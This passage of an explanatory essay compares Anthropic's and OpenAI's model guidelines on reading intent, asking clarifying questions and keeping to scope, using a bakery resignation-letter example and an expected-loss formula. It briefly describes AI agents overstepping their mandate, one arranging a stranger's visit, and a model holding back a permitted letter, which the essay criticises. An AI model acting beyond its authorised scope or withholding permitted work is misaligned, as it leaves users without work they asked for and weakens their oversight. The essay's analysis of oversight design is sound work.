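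The table compares Anthropic's January 2026 text with OpenAI's from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised its rules, but the summaries of the December and August updates in its *Model Release Notes* list no major change to the rules below.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Literal and implied wishes | Read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the goal behind them | Consider intent and context, but never pursue goals the instructions don't state or logically require |
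| Unstated standards | Meet the standards the person would expect without saying so | Assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, unless there are signs otherwise |
| Autonomy | Respect people's right to decide matters that are theirs to decide | Raise a concern, then respect the user's decision |
| Questions | On long tasks, keep working while waiting for an answer where possible, and pause before destructive steps | Look for the answer in the context first, then weigh a wrong guess against the cost of asking |
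| Scope | Stay within what the person has asked for and authorised | Agree on limits and keep to them, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest |
| Disagreement | Point out a mistaken plan, but leave the final decision to the person | Push back politely, as a conscientious employee would |

OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the rules on scope and side effects during a conversation, but even hints in the context can override the rule on clarifying questions. A user can tell the model to stop asking about details, but the model should still work within agreed limits.

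The clearest difference in substance is that OpenAI is stricter about scope. In its example, a model helping a user who is having trouble with a colleague may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never send a message on its own initiative. Anthropic treats staying in scope as one of several habits of a good professional, which leaves more to Claude's judgment. A strict rule is easier to test and for users to rely on, but judgment works better in cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI accepts that trust in more autonomous systems will depend partly on skills that rules can't fully capture, such as keeping track of what a user wants over time.

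OpenAI's assumption about the average person saves users from trivial questions. But like training on raters' average tastes, it makes the model more likely to guess wrong for users with unusual wishes.

### Tidying up an angry letter

Suppose the bakery's assistant manager is leaving after twice missing a promotion. They ask an AI to "tidy up my resignation letter", which contains several typos, a repetitive paragraph, and the sentence "You promised me this job twice and then gave it to your nephew." The anger is deliberate, but they don't mention that in the request.

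On a very literal reading, the model would only fix the spelling, while on a very liberal one it would write a gracious letter thanking the owner for the opportunity. The assumption about the average person favours the liberal reading, since most people who resign want a good reference. The letter's tone doesn't show which reading is right, because the writer could want to express the anger or have it removed.

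OpenAI has a rule that fits this case better, which is that a model asked to transform a text should leave alone anything the user didn't ask to change, though it may point out that other changes seem warranted. So the model should correct the errors, probably merge the repeated paragraph, keep the nephew, and offer a calmer version. Anthropic's guidance leads to much the same reply. How to leave a job is the writer's decision, and Claude can mention the risk to their job reference once without acting on it.

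One of OpenAI's examples is harder to reconcile with this. A user who plans to quit the next day asks for a professional resignation letter that makes clear they are tired of missing promotions. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model holds off drafting and reminds the user that they are saving for a home, and disapproves of one in which it just writes the letter.

The concern is reasonable, but withholding the letter seems a poor way to raise it. A draft doesn't commit the user to anything, and elsewhere OpenAI tells the model to attempt most tasks straight away and note such conflicts briefly. The model could write the letter and mention the savings in a sentence. Our assistant manager has already written their letter, so they would have even less patience for a discussion of their finances.

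### Working out when to ask

OpenAI uses two example requests to illustrate its rule on when a model should ask clarifying questions. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means the city in New York and state that assumption, because the user can correct a wrong guess in a few words. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card, the model should ask what they have in mind, because a generic card is of little use.

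The earlier rule for deleting records and setting spending limits is based on this comparison. The model should ask when p × L, the chance of a wrong guess times the loss it would cause, exceeds c, the burden of asking.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the assistant manager wants a calmer letter and a 30% chance that they want the anger kept. Answering a question takes them half a minute, and requesting another version takes one minute. By a simple calculation, calming the letter would take an average of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes of their time. Asking first would take 0.5 minutes, so the model should go ahead without asking.

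That calculation assumes that the writer will notice the change. Unwanted anger is easy to spot because the writer put it there, but unwanted calm can slip past in smoother prose, as the experiments on approval suggest. Let *d* be the chance that the writer notices, *r* the cost of putting the letter right, and *u* the cost if they send it without noticing. Then

L = d × r + (1 − d) × u

Suppose the writer would miss the change one time in ten and would give an hour to avoid sending the wrong letter. The expected loss from unwanted calm is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 minutes.

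| What the model does | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the letter calmer | 30% | 6.9 minutes | 2.07 minutes |
| Corrects errors and keeps the tone | 70% | 1 minute | 0.70 minutes |
| Asks first | – | – | 0.50 minutes |

Acting on the most likely reading, by writing the calmer letter, is now the worst choice. Asking is best, but a light edit with an offer to soften the tone is close behind and gives the writer something to use straight away. The calmer letter would be better than asking only if the writer caught about 99% of unwanted changes. Marking every change in the text could bring them close to that. So even when an edit is easy to undo, the model may still need to ask first if the person might not notice the change.

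Now suppose the AI is an agent with access to the assistant manager's email and is considering sending the letter to the owner. There is a 2% chance that the assistant manager wants to wait, perhaps until after a bonus arrives, and sending it too early would be equivalent to losing 40 hours' work. The expected loss from sending it without asking is 0.02 × 2,400 minutes, or 48 minutes, while a question takes half a minute. The agent should ask unless the chance that the assistant manager wants to wait is below about 1 in 4,800.

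An agent can sometimes lower L instead of asking. For example, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI recommends offering to archive them so the user can get them back. Here, the agent could leave the letter in the drafts folder.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula requires the true chance of a wrong guess, but the model has only its own estimate. If it reads "tidy up" as meaning only "make polite", it might put the chance of error at 1% when the true chance is 30%. From that estimate, it correctly calculates that calming the letter would waste an expected 0.07 minutes, so it doesn't ask.

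This failure is probably common. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites research showing that models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong. In the database tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps in a task from its description alone, and a model can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. A fixed rule such as "never send a letter without asking" doesn't depend on the model's estimate, so it is safer for steps that nobody can undo.

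The formula also fails on long tasks if an agent applies it one step at a time. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each with an expected loss of 0.4 minutes, and asking a question takes 0.5 minutes. The agent never asks, and the expected loss over the whole task reaches 80 minutes. If all 200 steps depend on the same doubtful assumption, one question at the start would have prevented most of that loss. An agent would do better to list its main assumptions and apply the formula to each.

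The burden of asking also rises if users get so many questions that they stop reading them. The formula leaves out everyone but the user unless someone adds them. If the agent sends the letter by mistake, some of the harm will fall on the bakery's owner and the nephew.

### Whether the rules change what models do

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in new situations. OpenAI says techniques for preventing this help but don't fully solve the problem.

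*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says the tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports that newer models comply better and believes that most of the improvement is genuine, though the older models were at a slight disadvantage because the tests hold them to rules written later. A few examples per rule can show whether a model roughly understands the rule, but not how often it would, for example, soften a user's angry letter without saying so.

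Anthropic says the constitution is crucial to training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company is in a good position to know, but its statement doesn't show how often Claude follows any particular part of the document.

The coding tests described earlier suggest that models don't yet ask questions as the rules require. OpenAI's rule against trivial questions was public well before GPT-5.5, yet most of that model's questions in the study by Fang and colleagues were unnecessary. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested struggled when they had to decide when to ask. Asking helped much more in the study by Li and colleagues, but the researchers had told those models to ask.

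Light editing is not reliable either, since some of the grammar edits that Abdulhai and colleagues collected changed what the student had argued.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the published rules, because none compared a model trained with the rules to an otherwise identical one trained without them. A good experiment would make that comparison on requests from people who had privately recorded what they wanted. Until someone does it, the assistant manager would be wise to add "but keep the anger" to the request, because models follow stated instructions far more reliably than they guess unstated ones.

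### Agreeing on a mandate before the work starts

On a longer task, the user and the agent can settle many questions at the start. OpenAI calls the result a *scope of autonomy*. It sets out which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model lists what it intends to do: assume the user prefers non-stop flights, spend at most $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. The user had not mentioned any of these, so the list lets them correct the model's guesses before it acts on them. Every scope, meaning the limits on what the model may do, must also have an expiry time, and any other agents that help must keep to the same limits.

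Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop a similar idea for agents that work continuously. In their example, a research-group leader has an agent that sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she spent a minute checking each of 30 items an hour, she would lose half her time. Checking only the overall pattern later would be too coarse to protect what she cares about.

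Under one proposal, the user writes a *normative agenda* in advance. It consists of rules, constraints, values and *escalation conditions*, which are circumstances in which the agent must hand a decision back to the user. The agent works within the agenda. Afterwards, the user inspects the agent's logs and its reasons for what it did, and revises the agenda for the next round. The user reviews actions as they happen mainly when an escalation condition calls for it.

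This resembles the advice of the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought that managers should set goals and constraints, then assess the results. But human employees also learn an organisation's values from training and from talking to coworkers. Baum and colleagues argue that users can't count on an agent to learn this way, so users must state their broader reasons.

A reason can be *proximal*, meaning it concerns the action at hand, such as sending this reply today, or *distal*, such as keeping unpublished research confidential. A research group's agent could answer a journalist promptly and politely, as asked, and still reveal an unpublished result.

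The proposal requires users to write down their values, which is harder than writing down a budget, and people often discover what they care about only when an agent gets it wrong. Baum and colleagues allow for this through repeated revision. They identify four ways the arrangement can fail: the user leaves something out, the system mistranslates the agenda, the agent doesn't comply, or the user misses the problem when inspecting the logs.

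They also hold the user responsible for what the agent does, even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems fair when the agenda had an obvious gap, but less so when the agent ignored a clear rule, since the company that built it was better able to prevent that.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* focuses more on situations the mandate doesn't foresee. It borrows the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions people carry out without thinking. A wide zone becomes risky when agents pass work along a chain, because each may pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. The paper proposes that agents notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenge it or ask a person. That would help, but it relies on the same ability to recognise ambiguity that the ask-or-act formula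 needs.

The paper's other suggestion is to match the amount of control to the task, which avoids this problem. Steps that can't be undone need stricter control, matters of taste need rounds of feedback, and an agent can do easily verified work on its own. By this standard, the resignation letter needs a second draft to get the tone right and a firm rule about sending it.

### Discretion over methods, authority over promises

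There is a good case for giving an agent wide discretion within its mandate. An agent that asks about every choice saves its user little time, and OpenAI warns that people can get used to approving everything when the scope is too narrow. An agent also learns things during the task that neither it nor the user knew at the start. If the hotel near Canary Wharf is full, for example, most travellers would rather find a room booked ten minutes away than wake up to a question. Limits keep the damage small when the agent decides without asking, since an agent with a $4,000 limit can't waste more than that on the trip.

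A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from making promises on the user's behalf. If the agent tells a client that the user will come to dinner, the client plans around it, and the user can't cancel without letting someone down. This is a reason to leave commitments to other people up to the user, even when the agent can decide everything else.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about how much work a system needs to achieve a result. Organising a group of agents takes work, and Sunehag argues that it can create shared commitments and goals that no user assigned, including keeping the group going. An agent should therefore learn to leave its users in charge of social arrangements, even when other agents or devices try to redirect it. Having one agent keep the records and direct the others, under a person's control, could also avoid some of the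 work of coordination.

The concern about societies of agents is speculative, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it. As far as anyone has reported, no other agents were involved when Matt Robb's agent arranged for a stranger to come to his building.

Taken strictly, the recommendation would rule out much of what the research leader wants from her agent, because scheduling a meeting and turning down a request are both social arrangements. She could instead authorise particular kinds of commitment in advance, such as half-hour meetings with her own students, and require the agent to ask about any other kind. The agent should not extend that list itself or let the person it is dealing with extend it. The assistant manager could divide the work similarly, letting the agent correct the letter's punctuation but personally deciding whether to send it to the owner.
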